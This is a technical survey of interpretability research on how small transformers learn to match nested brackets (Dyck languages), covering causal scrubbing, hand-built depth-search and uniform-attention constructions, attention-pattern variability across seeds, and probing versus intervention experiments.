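Scheurer and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs whose correct explanations they knew. It often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the loss increased as the proposed order became more wrong. But some false hypotheses also got perfect scores. In one example, the task is to output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, which corrects some answers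 and makes as many others wrong. The average error is one half before and after, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

This kind of cancellation requires a program that already makes many errors. It probably did not inflate the bracket scores much, because the network's original loss was almost zero and scrubbing could hardly improve any answer. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average. In reply, Redwood researchers suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, and Scheurer and colleagues agreed that one version of this would avoid their main counterexamples.

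### Later judgements

A few months after publication, one author wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to believe that an explanation scoring about 95 per cent was basically correct. The actual scores showed only that the explanations were partly correct, and he did not know how useful a partly correct explanation is.

Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's developers or perhaps the same one, took a bleaker view in a later review of the work.

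Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but thought the main contribution was negative results about interpretability. The method had also exposed gaps in a popular explanation of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue repeated sequences. A simple version of that explanation recovered only 35 per cent of the loss, and Redwood Research had to revise it several times to reach 86 per cent. According to Shlegeris, these results were part of why the group abandoned interpretability research, and few others built on the method. He thought others had avoided it because it is tedious to implement, makes explanations look bad, and measures something the field pays little attention to. A reply to his review listed several successful uses on very small models, including one in which an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

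Other researchers have mostly adopted weaker tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes how later work dropped the requirement to explain every part of a network and tested only whether a connection matters for the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing, but reports that its own explanations are not fully faithful by that standard. It tests them by replacing activations with their averages, a test that proved much easier to pass.

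Passing a stricter test would not prove a hypothesis correct either, because a hypothesis can pass one test and fail another. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares causal scrubbing with two alternatives, one of them based on interchange interventions. Each of the three methods accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

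## Matching several bracket types by depth in two-layer transformers

A transformer can get the bracket depth by averaging over a string. When there are several bracket types, it also needs the type of the bracket on top of the stack, which the average doesn't provide. A second layer can find that bracket by looking for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In the prefix `([]{}`, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The current depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the first one, so `)` is the legal closing bracket.

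The rule works for every valid prefix because the latest opening bracket at the current depth d is always the stack top. The stack top is an opening bracket at depth d, and a later opening bracket could reach that depth only if the depth first fell to d − 1, which would have closed the stack top.

### Attention on the stack top

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict the set of legal next brackets. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and a test string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. None of the transformers had position encodings, and only some read a start marker before the first bracket. The LSTMs used for comparison had about as many parameters.

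| Network | Dyck-2, 76 to 100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102 to 126 | Dyck-4, 76 to 100 | Dyck-4, 102 to 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start marker | 93.3% | 58.8% | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| Transformer without start marker | 14.5% | about 0% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
| LSTM without start marker | 88.3% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 60.2% |

The marker greatly raised the transformers' scores on these languages but slightly lowered the LSTMs'. On Dyck-1, where counting is enough, all the networks scored at least 98.9 per cent.

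As on Dyck-(1,2), the marker helps because it lets an averaging head distinguish runs of opening brackets of different lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the networks' internal vectors on `((()))`. Without the marker, the three opening brackets had identical vectors on reaching the second layer, so attention there could not have distinguished them. The marker also gives the second layer something to attend to when no bracket is open.

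In the second layer of the networks with a marker, each position put nearly all its attention on the stack top, or on the marker if the stack was empty. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues called a string compatible with a stack if the strongest attention at its closing brackets, except those that emptied the stack, fell on the bracket that a stack would have on top. At the training lengths, every string was compatible in these networks. On longer strings, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more across lengths.

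That correlation is weak evidence that the predictions depend on this attention, because any two quantities that decline with length will correlate. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not alter the attention, but Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) later blocked it in similar networks, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, and accuracy collapsed. But networks can also predict well without stack-like attention. The Dyck-2 network without a marker had almost no compatible strings even at 40 to 50 symbols, where its predictions were close to perfect.

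Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the networks with a marker compute much like a stack automaton. But the attention patterns show only which bracket a network reads, not how it finds that bracket.

### A search by depth

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a two-layer transformer for Dyck-(k,m) by hand. At each position i, it stores a code for the bracket type, a bit o_i that is 1 for an opening bracket or the start marker, and the position as a fraction i/n, where n is the length of the input.

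1. An averaging head in the first layer computes depth divided by position, d_i/i. Another head, or an extra position encoding, supplies 1/i.
2. The first feedforward network turns these two numbers into a depth code c_i, which is a point on a circle.
3. A head in the second layer gives every position j up to the current one the score 20m²(c_i · c_j) + 2o_j + j/n, and reads the position with the highest score.
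4. The second feedforward network allows the closing bracket of the type it has read, or the end of the string if it has read the start marker. It also allows any opening bracket if the depth is below m.

The depth code is necessary because attention scores are products. If the network used depth itself, a position at depth 1 would give its highest score to the deepest bracket and not to one at depth 1. Two points on a circle, by contrast, have the largest product when they coincide. Yao and colleagues place depth d at the angle

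θ(d) = arctan( d / (m + 2 − d) )

The feedforward network first computes d/i and (m + 2 − d)/i, which are simple sums of the two numbers it receives. Their ratio does not depend on i. Layer normalization then rescales the pair to a fixed length, leaving only the angle. Other information in the vector would interfere with this rescaling, so the network sets that information to zero beforehand. The residual connection, which adds a block's input back to its output, then restores the information.

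For m = 2, depths 0, 1 and 2 lie at 0, 18.4 and 45 degrees. The table shows the scores at the last position of `([]{}`, with n = 10 and the start marker at position 0, depth 0.

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Depth term | Opening term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 75.9 | 2 | 0 | 77.9 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 80 | 2 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 71.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 73.8 |
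| 3 | `]` | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0.3 | 80.3 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 71.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 74.0 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 80.5 |

The first bracket gets the highest score, so `)` is legal. The factor 20m² ensures that a wrong depth always lowers a bracket's score by more than 2 points. Being a closing bracket lowers it by exactly 2, while position adds at most 1. Position therefore affects the result only among opening brackets at the right depth, where the latest one scores highest.

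This works exactly if attention reads only the highest-scoring position. With these scores, ordinary attention would give the first bracket 72 per cent of the weight, so the network has to multiply the scores by a large factor. That factor must grow with the length of the string, because two opening brackets at the same depth can be only two positions apart, and their scores then differ by 2/n. For n = 1,000, the factor must be about 2,300 to give the later bracket 100 times the weight of the earlier one.

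The number of values stored at each position grows only with log k, whereas the memory of a recurrent network has to grow with m log k. But the transformer keeps a vector for every symbol, so in total it stores far more than a stack would. It also needs more precise numbers for longer strings. Yao and colleagues proved that no transformer with hard attention can recognise even Dyck-(k,2) for strings of every length n unless its precision grows at least in proportion to log n.

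*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that a start marker and a mask are enough for a transformer to compute both position and depth without explicit position encodings. The networks of Ebrahimi and colleagues that had a start marker could therefore have searched by depth, even though they had no position encodings.

### How the search differs from a stack

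After `([]{}`, a pushdown automaton's stack contains only `(`. The transformer still has vectors for all five symbols, and its search for the unclosed bracket skips `[` and `{` because their depths don't match. At the next position, it recomputes the depth from the whole string and searches again. A failed search therefore affects only one prediction, whereas a pushdown automaton that pops the wrong bracket has the wrong stack from then on.

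An intervention could distinguish the network from a pushdown automaton. If a researcher replaced the depth code at the last position of `([]{}` with the code for depth 2, the search would return `{` and the network would predict `}`, even though the `{` is already closed. A pushdown automaton could not return `{` because it would already have discarded it. The LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand also erases a bracket when it is closed.

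Some stacks in computer memory would pass the same test, because popping them only moves a pointer and leaves the old entry in place until a new one overwrites it. To rule these out, the researcher could also block attention to `{`. The search would then return `[`, which such a stack would have overwritten with `{`.

The search also misses some errors. In `([)`, the averaging head counts the closing bracket without regard to its type, so the depth is 1 and the network predicts `)` as if the string were still valid. This doesn't matter when the network only has to continue valid strings. To recognise invalid ones, Yao and colleagues use three layers. For each closing bracket, the network finds the latest opening bracket at the depth just before it and compares the types, and the last layer collects any errors.

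### Removing matched pairs layer by layer

Yao and colleagues also designed a transformer that matches brackets without computing depth. It crosses out matching pairs from the inside out. On `([]{})`, the first layer crosses out `[]` and `{}`. This leaves `(` and `)` next to each other, and the second layer crosses them out.

Each position has a bit that records whether its bracket is matched. One head attends to the nearest unmatched bracket to the left, using the score j/n minus this bit, so that any unmatched bracket scores at least as high as every matched one. Another head does the same to the right. If the nearest unmatched bracket to the right of an opening bracket is a closing bracket of the same type, the feedforward network marks both as matched. If it is a closing bracket of a different type, the network records an error. A final layer accepts the string if there are no errors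 and no unmatched brackets.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with `(())(()())`. The first round removes the three innermost pairs and leaves `()()`, which the second round removes. The number of rounds depends on how deeply the brackets are nested, not on how many there are. Each level of nesting needs its own layer, so Dyck-(20,10) would require ten layers plus one for the final check. The search by depth always needs only two layers to predict the next symbol.

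The two methods also use different parts of the string. To cross out an opening bracket, the network needs information from the closing bracket after it. A transformer that masks later symbols cannot use that information, so it could not use pair removal in this form.

### Training on depth-limited brackets

Yao and colleagues trained masked transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(8,10), using strings of up to 700 symbols. They scored the networks only on choosing the right type of closing bracket. Networks with two or more layers were nearly perfect on new strings of the same lengths as those in training. This is good evidence against pair removal, which would need far more than two layers for strings nested ten deep.

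On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, accuracy depended on how the networks encoded position. It stayed almost perfect when position was a single number that rises steadily along the string, as in the hand-built network, and fell with learned encodings and with the usual sine and cosine ones. Yao and colleagues regard this as support for their theory, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism, because encodings that do not extend to new positions would probably hurt any method that uses position.

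They then compared two-layer transformers with LSTMs on 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. The transformers scored above 94 per cent on the longer strings in every language. The LSTMs fell below 80 per cent on the three languages that required the most memory, two with 128 bracket types and one with 32. These LSTMs had at most 50 units, while the slot design of Hewitt and colleagues would need at least 200 for each of these languages. The LSTMs' low scores are therefore unsurprising, although 50 units could in principle store that many brackets.

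Yao and colleagues did not look for a depth code inside their trained networks. They suggest that a search by depth explains why Ebrahimi and colleagues saw stack-like attention, and why the pattern became less regular in deeper strings. A depth code for unlimited nesting has to fit ever more depths into the same arc, which would make it hard to learn. Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks also became less accurate with depth. With a start marker, their accuracy on Dyck-2 was about 94 per cent at depth 10 and about 72 per cent at depth 20.

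More recent results also suggest that unlimited depth is difficult for transformers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size tested when depth was limited to four. Without a depth limit, they solved both languages only up to length 64, even though an averaging head should be enough for Dyck-1.

### The depth algorithm in trained networks

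*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) looked for the algorithm of Yao and colleagues in two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10). The networks had one attention head per layer, 32 numbers per position and learned position encodings.

The networks were tested on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, where guessing the type would be right 5 per cent of the time. They soon became perfect on test strings that had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types. Later they reached near-perfect accuracy on new patterns too. Their accuracy was about 75 per cent on strings nested more deeply than any in training, up to a depth of 20.

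The attention patterns and activations resembled the hand-built algorithm. The first-layer head attended broadly across the prefix, and opening and closing brackets contributed opposite values. The second-layer head attended most to the stack top. Friedman and colleagues plotted the queries and keys, the vectors that this head compares, along the few directions in which they varied most. A vector's direction reflected its depth, and later positions had longer vectors. A longer key gets a higher score from a query that points the same way, so this arrangement favours the latest bracket at the right depth.

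The trained networks also differed from the hand-built algorithm. The first-layer head gave extra weight to the start marker, and the values it averaged included position and bracket type, which a depth count doesn't need. Another direction in the second layer separated odd depths from even ones. This is a useful shortcut because a position and its stack top are always an even number of symbols apart, but it doesn't distinguish depth 2 from depth 4. When the networks made errors at moderate depths, their attention often fell on a bracket two levels too high or too low.

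The errors on deeper strings are not strong evidence against a search by depth. The depth code of Yao and colleagues is guaranteed to give each depth a different value only up to depth m + 1, which is 11 for this language, so the hand-built network might also fail at greater depths.

### Simplified versions of the attention

Plots of a few directions show only part of the information in 32 dimensions. To test whether the rest mattered, Friedman and colleagues built simplified versions of the second-layer head and ran the network with each one.

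| Simplification | Agreement on familiar patterns | Difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only a few main directions of the queries and keys | nearly 100% with four directions | much less accurate on new patterns |
| Replace each query and key with the centre of its cluster | close | less faithful on new patterns and greater depths |
| Put all the attention on the highest-scoring position | close | faithful on new patterns, slightly more accurate than the original on greater depths |

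Friedman and colleagues derived the main directions and the clusters from 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns could therefore wrongly conclude that the plots contained the whole algorithm. The simplified network's attention tended to land too early in the string, at an even distance from the correct bracket. It kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

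The loss also affects new strings from the training distribution. Long balanced strings have so many possible patterns that almost every new string has a pattern not seen in training. Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on these strings and on long strings with new patterns. The familiar patterns all came from strings of at most 30 symbols, so the close agreement in the table applies only to an unusually easy set.

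Even a simplified version that kept eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded. In the plots, the vectors for these unseen depths lay roughly where expected but closer together. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network separates them partly along directions in which vectors from the training strings vary little, and which the simplification therefore drops.

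Putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position causes the opposite problem, because it overstates how well the network carries out the hand-built algorithm. On deeper strings, the original head sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but gave others enough weight to cause a wrong prediction. The simplified head reads only the right bracket in these cases, so it follows the algorithm more closely than the trained network does.

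A low-dimensional picture can therefore suggest that the network searches by depth, but it cannot confirm that the search works as shown. The main directions are those along which the activations vary most, and a direction with little variation can still decide which bracket the network selects. Testing the picture requires running the simplified network on strings that need finer distinctions and comparing its errors with the original's. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not predict where the vectors for unseen depths would lie, because they had not worked out how the first layer produces them.

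## Different attention patterns that solve the same bracket task

The plots that Friedman and colleagues made of their networks left out small differences that the networks needed. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic problem in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They argue that an attention pattern cannot reveal a network's algorithm, because very different patterns can solve the same bracket task. They call methods "myopic" if they examine one part of a network at a time.

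### Matched pairs that cancel

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers that read a start marker and then predict each next symbol of a Dyck-(k,m) string. They assume that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Attention in the second layer adds up contributions from all the brackets so far, and a feedforward network turns the sum into a prediction.

A closed pair of brackets doesn't affect which symbols may come next. For example, the same symbols are legal after `([]` as after `([][][]`. The contributions of the two brackets in a closed pair should therefore cancel.

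Suppose the network has just read a closing bracket q, and at least one bracket is still open. (If the last symbol is an opening bracket, its own type determines which closing bracket is legal, so the network doesn't need the earlier ones.) Each bracket x contributes

u(x, q) = exp(s(x, q)) · V(x)

where s(x, q) is the attention score and V(x) is the value vector that attention reads from x. Attention normally divides these contributions by the sum of the exponentials. In this design, layer normalization rescales the result to length 1 immediately afterwards, so the division makes no difference.

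For an opening bracket o and its partner c, cancelling means

u(o, q) + u(c, q) = 0

This requires V(o) and V(c) to point in opposite directions. Their lengths must also make up for any difference in attention:

s(o, q) − s(c, q) = ln( |V(c)| / |V(o)| )

The right side does not contain q, so the gap between the two scores must be the same for every closing bracket q. With e(x) for the first layer's output, and W_K and W_Q for the matrices that produce keys and queries, this becomes

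(e(o) − e(c))^T W_K^T W_Q (e(q1) − e(q2)) = 0

for any two closing brackets q1 and q2 that leave something open. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It restricts attention very little, and in particular it doesn't require the stack top to have a high score.

### Why perfect networks must balance

Wen and colleagues prove that a network of this kind must satisfy the condition if it predicts optimally at every length. Their argument resembles the pumping lemma, in which repeating part of a string shows that a finite-state machine cannot recognise certain languages.

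1. Take two prefixes that differ only in the stack top, such as `([]` and `[[]`. Both end in `]` at depth 1, but the legal closing bracket is `)` after the first and `]` after the second.
2. Insert n copies of `()` after the first bracket of each prefix. The legal next symbols stay the same.
3. Each copy adds the same vector, w = u(o, q) + u(c, q), to the second layer's sum. The sums for the two prefixes are v1 + nw and v2 + nw.
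4. Layer normalization rescales both sums to length 1. If w is not zero, both approach w/|w| as n grows, and the difference between v1 and v2 disappears.
5. The feedforward network is continuous, so its two predictions also converge, although the prefixes need different closing brackets. The network can avoid this failure only if w = 0.

For example, let v1 = (1, 0, 0), v2 = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0, 0.1). The distance between the rescaled vectors is 1.41 with no inserted pairs, 1.00 with ten, 0.14 with a hundred and 0.014 with a thousand. A small imbalance may therefore be harmless on short training strings but ruin the predictions on long ones.

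A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. It shows that a matched pair's contribution, relative to the size of the signal the network needs, is at most a constant divided by N. The theorem requires a very low loss, because the network must be accurate even on the rarest strings. For Dyck-(2,4) with equal chances of opening and closing, it applies from N = 33, where the loss must be below about 2 × 10^-40. No ordinary training run comes close to that, so the theorem does not establish that trained networks balance their pairs.

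### A solution with uniform attention

If every attention score is zero, both sides of the balance condition are zero. Wen and colleagues use this to prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position encodings can generate depth-limited bracket sequences of any length.

The first layer computes depth by averaging, with the start marker supplying the scale. The second layer has a separate coordinate for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its coordinate, and its partner subtracts 1 from the same one. On `([])[()`, the contributions are:

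| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `(` | `)` | |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Round, depth 1 | +1 | | | −1 | | | | 0 |
| Square, depth 1 | | | | | +1 | | | +1 |
| Round, depth 2 | | | | | | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Square, depth 2 | | +1 | −1 | | | | | 0 |

Only the open square bracket remains. The feedforward network reads the current depth, 1, from the last symbol, detects the square bracket in the depth-1 coordinates, and allows `]`. It doesn't have to search for the top of the stack because the sum contains the whole stack.

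Each coordinate is in effect a counter that only holds 0 or 1. The network needs km of them, 8 for Dyck-(2,4) and 200 for Dyck-(20,10), so the method requires a depth limit. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed as uniform, and these reached more than 99 per cent accuracy. This is strong evidence that the task does not require selective attention, at least on the short strings they used.

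### What the assumptions allow and exclude

In the uniform solution, most of the computation happens in the feedforward network after the second layer. In the proof, this network has six layers and a width proportional to k²m². Four layers find the type of the bracket on top of the stack, and two convert it into probabilities.

The proof also depends on where layer normalization is applied. Standard GPT networks add the attention output to the block's input before normalizing, whereas the network in the proof normalizes the attention output alone. In a standard network, the useful part of a balanced sum shrinks as the string gets longer, while the block's input stays the same size. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their construction no longer works at every length there, although pairs must still balance.

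Because the restricted first layer discards position, it also makes stack-like attention impossible on some strings. The prefixes `()[()` and `[](()` both end in `)` at depth 1. In the first, the stack top is `[`, and there is a closed `(` at the same depth. In the second, the stack top is `(`, and the closed bracket at that depth is `[`. If attention depends only on type and depth, it must have the same preference between `(` and `[` at depth 1 in both prefixes, so it picks the wrong bracket in at least one.

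This does not weaken the existence proof because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a network with a less restricted first layer has even more solutions available. But when networks with the restricted layer don't develop stack-like attention, that is not evidence about which solutions ordinary training tends to produce.

### Searching without position encodings

A transformer with a less restricted first layer can use stack-like attention even without position encodings. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Daichi Hayakawa and Issei Sato build a three-layer transformer for Dyck-k with no depth limit. Its first layer uses the start marker to encode each position as a point on a circle, and the other two carry out the search by depth.

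The width of this network grows only with log k, which Hayakawa and Sato present as an advantage over the construction of Wen and colleagues. The network can be narrower because selective attention passes the feedforward network a single bracket type that it can use directly, whereas uniform attention passes it the whole stack, in which it must find the top. The proof for the narrower design makes its own unrealistic assumption that numbers can be infinitely precise.

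Hayakawa and Sato also trained transformers on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 840. They measured the probability the networks assigned to the right closing bracket, given that some closing bracket came next. Networks with position encodings did better at the training lengths but much worse on the longer strings, where networks without the encodings lost only a little accuracy.

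The start marker made no noticeable difference in these experiments, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that it helped greatly. Hayakawa and Sato prove that a network can create its own start signal if the first two symbols differ. When bracket types are equally likely, the second symbol repeats the first at most one time in eight in Dyck-8, but up to half the time in Dyck-2. This may partly explain the disagreement, since the missing marker also mattered less on Dyck-4 than on Dyck-2 for the networks of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Scoring may also contribute, because Ebrahimi and colleagues scored whole strings, which makes errors far more visible.

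### Attention in trained networks

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols to see which solutions training finds. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time on new strings of similar lengths. Their second-layer attention patterns differed between random seeds and were mostly not stack-like.

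Wen and colleagues compared two networks' attention on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))` by summing the squared differences between all the attention weights. They averaged this sum over 40 random seeds.

| Networks | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with linear position encodings | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encodings | 2.27 |
| Restricted first layer | 0.24 |
| Random attention | 2.85 |

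The standard networks' attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns do. Random patterns differ by less than the maximum because their weights are spread over many positions. Two networks that put all their weight on different positions would differ by 2 in every row of the comparison, or about 30 over the whole string.

The measure also includes rows that don't affect the predictions. Of the 16 symbols in the test string, eight are opening brackets and two are closing brackets that empty the stack. A network can predict what follows these ten without second-layer attention, so its attention in those rows can vary. Only the other six rows have to supply the type of an earlier bracket.

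The figure also does not measure how far a pattern is from being stack-like. Networks with the restricted first layer had very similar attention patterns when they used a separate code for each combination of type and depth. Yet most of the patterns Wen and colleagues found in networks with a restricted layer were not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the learning rate and the choice of code.

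In further experiments, Wen and colleagues trained two- and three-layer networks on languages with two or three bracket types and depth limits of four or eight. On test strings of 19 symbols, the variation in the first layer was only 0.05 to 0.23, compared with 3.33 for random attention. In the second layer it was 5.1 to 9.3, and in the third about 24 to 26. The first-layer attention was close to uniform, as one would expect if it computes depth by averaging. The networks therefore seem to perform the first step similarly and differ mainly in how they retrieve the bracket type.

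### Longer strings and a penalty for imbalance

Wen and colleagues' networks did much worse on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and they conclude that the networks had not found the correct parsing algorithm. The varied attention patterns are therefore evidence that many solutions work on short strings, but not that training finds many solutions that work at every length.

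Wen and colleagues then tried to improve the networks by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the network's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string preceded by a block of nested, fully closed brackets. For instance, the predictions for `[(` and `(())[(` should be the same.

In networks with the restricted first layer, the penalty reduced the imbalance between matched brackets and raised accuracy on the long strings. Among networks trained on complete strings, those with less imbalance tended to generalise better. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings that could stop before all their brackets were closed, this correlation disappeared, although the penalty still helped. The penalty also exposes the network to extra strings and directly trains it to ignore closed brackets, so these results do not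 prove that better balance caused the improvement.

### Why other networks have stack-like attention

Wen and colleagues concluded that we should not expect standard training to produce the stack-like patterns that Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported. Later networks trained on Dyck-(20,10) do not fit this conclusion. Friedman and colleagues found that second-layer attention went mostly to the top of the stack, and Sharma and colleagues found an even sharper pattern.

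| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2 | 20 |
| Depth limit | 4 | 10 |
| Length of training strings | under 28 symbols | 22 to 512 symbols, average 146.5 |
| Layers and heads | two layers, one head each | two layers, one head each |
| Numbers per position | mostly 50 | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Position encodings | linear or none | learned |
| Second-layer attention | varied, mostly not stack-like | about 98 to 99.7% of the weight on the stack top |

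The last figure is for networks with 64 numbers per position. Uniform attention would put about 1.3 per cent of the weight on the stack top. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and a depth limit of up to 18. In all four, the stack top received at least 98 per cent of the weight.

Wen and colleagues tested some possible reasons for the difference. Their attention patterns varied whether or not the networks used linear position encodings, and still varied with a third bracket type, a depth limit of eight, or a third layer. None of these changes made stack-like attention the usual result. Very long training is also an unlikely cause, because although Sharma and colleagues trained their main networks for 500,000 steps, the attention had settled on the stack top within the first 5,000.

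Nobody has varied string length while holding everything else fixed, but there is good reason to expect length to affect which attention pattern a network learns. In a standard network, the signal from uniform attention shrinks as strings get longer, while the signal from attention to the stack top can stay the same size. Uniform attention would therefore be at a much greater disadvantage on strings of 500 symbols than on strings of 27.

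Network size relative to the language is another untested explanation. The uniform solution needs 8 coordinates for Dyck-(2,4), which fit into 50 numbers per position, but it needs 200 for Dyck-(20,10), which do not fit into 64 if each coordinate has its own direction. Selective attention needs far fewer coordinates, as Hayakawa and Sato's design shows. But the number of bracket types cannot be the whole explanation, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like attention on short Dyck-2 strings, though with more heads and no depth limit.

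The learned position encodings and the learning rate may also matter. Wen and colleagues trained most of the standard networks whose patterns they show at ten times the learning rate that Sharma and colleagues used.

The random seed also affects which mechanism a network learns on the larger language, though apparently less. Sharma and colleagues retrained their network with several other seeds and mostly found the same mechanism, but one network reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in its first layer instead of its second. It is unclear how common such exceptions are, because Sharma and colleagues tried far fewer seeds than Wen and colleagues, who used 40.

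### Single parts and whole networks

Attention can also look meaningful when it is not. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy bracket strings, a task that requires no information from other positions. In a one-layer network with over 90 per cent accuracy, attention appeared to pick out closing brackets, a pattern unrelated to copying. The network could carry each symbol to the output through its residual connection without using the attention output.

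They extend the argument from attention to weights with a theorem about pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. Given two small transformers that compute different functions, a large enough random transformer can almost certainly be pruned to imitate either one. The two pruned versions can be identical in any single weight matrix chosen beforehand, so inspecting that matrix alone cannot determine which function the network computes. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in trained networks.

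Wen and colleagues reject conclusions drawn from a single part of a transformer, but despite their paper's title, they do not claim that transformers are uninterpretable. They say their results do not contradict research that works out the circuit of a particular network. They also accept that interpretable attention patterns can emerge, although they expect them to be infrequent.

In the uniform solution, the vector that attention produces contains the entire stack, even though the attention pattern contains no information about the brackets. A probe could read the stack from that vector, and an interchange intervention could replace one open bracket with another.

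Interventions on attention could also distinguish this solution from a search for the stack top. Blocking attention to the stack top would damage both, because both depend on its type, so blocking attention to a bracket from an already closed pair is more informative. Suppose a researcher blocks the `)` at position 4 in `([])[()`. A network that searches for the stack top gives that bracket almost no weight and should still predict `]`. In the uniform network, nothing would cancel the first `(`. The sum would then contain both a round and a square bracket at depth 1, and the feedforward network could not determine which was still open.

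## Which decodable variables the bracket network uses

Sharma and colleagues blocked their bracket transformers' attention to the stack top, and the networks could no longer close distant brackets. When they removed the depth directions from the activations, the networks worked about as well as before, although a probe could decode depth from the same activations. They conclude that a network may not use a variable that a probe can decode. Their evidence is strong for the stack top but much weaker for depth, because they seem to have removed depth after the network had already found the matching bracket.

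### Three variables and their probes

The main score for these two-layer networks is long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets with the correct type, counting only those at least ten positions after their partners. It was at least 98.2 per cent on Dyck-(20,10) and 99.8 per cent on the four harder languages.

Sharma and colleagues looked for tree distance as well as depth and the stack top. One can draw a bracket string as a tree in which each matched pair is a branching point, with the two brackets and everything between them attached below it. Tree distance is the number of steps between two symbols along the branches. An opening bracket and its partner are always two steps apart, however many symbols lie between them.

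All three probes read the output of the second layer. The table shows correlations with the true value for depth and tree distance, and accuracy for the type of the stack top. The last two columns show results for probes trained on short or shallow strings and tested on much longer or deeper ones.

| Variable | Similar strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
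| Tree distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Stack top | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe for tree distance performed poorly. Even on similar strings, its squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average distance. The depth probe explained 44 per cent of the variance on Dyck-(20,10) and 71 to 89 per cent on the harder languages. If the networks represent depth exactly, the probe missed part of that information, and removing the directions it found could leave the rest in place.

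### Blocking attention to the stack top

Sharma and colleagues blocked a link by setting its attention score to minus infinity, so that the position received no weight. On the harder languages, blocking the second-layer link to the stack top reduced long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

Subtracting the fall for each language from its original accuracy gives a more telling comparison.

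| Language | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the link | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without the link, the networks do no better than chance, so the bracket type has no other route to the prediction. Blocking other links has little effect, which is also evidence against the uniform solution of Wen and colleagues, because that solution needs both brackets of every closed pair.

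A second experiment located the step at which the bracket type reaches the position of the prediction. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket, for example from `([]` to `{[]`, and kept the pairs of strings for which this change made the network predict the wrong closing bracket. They ran the network on the changed string and replaced one vector with its value from the original run. Replacing the vector at the position of the prediction restored essentially no answers when done before the second layer's attention, and all of them when done after it.

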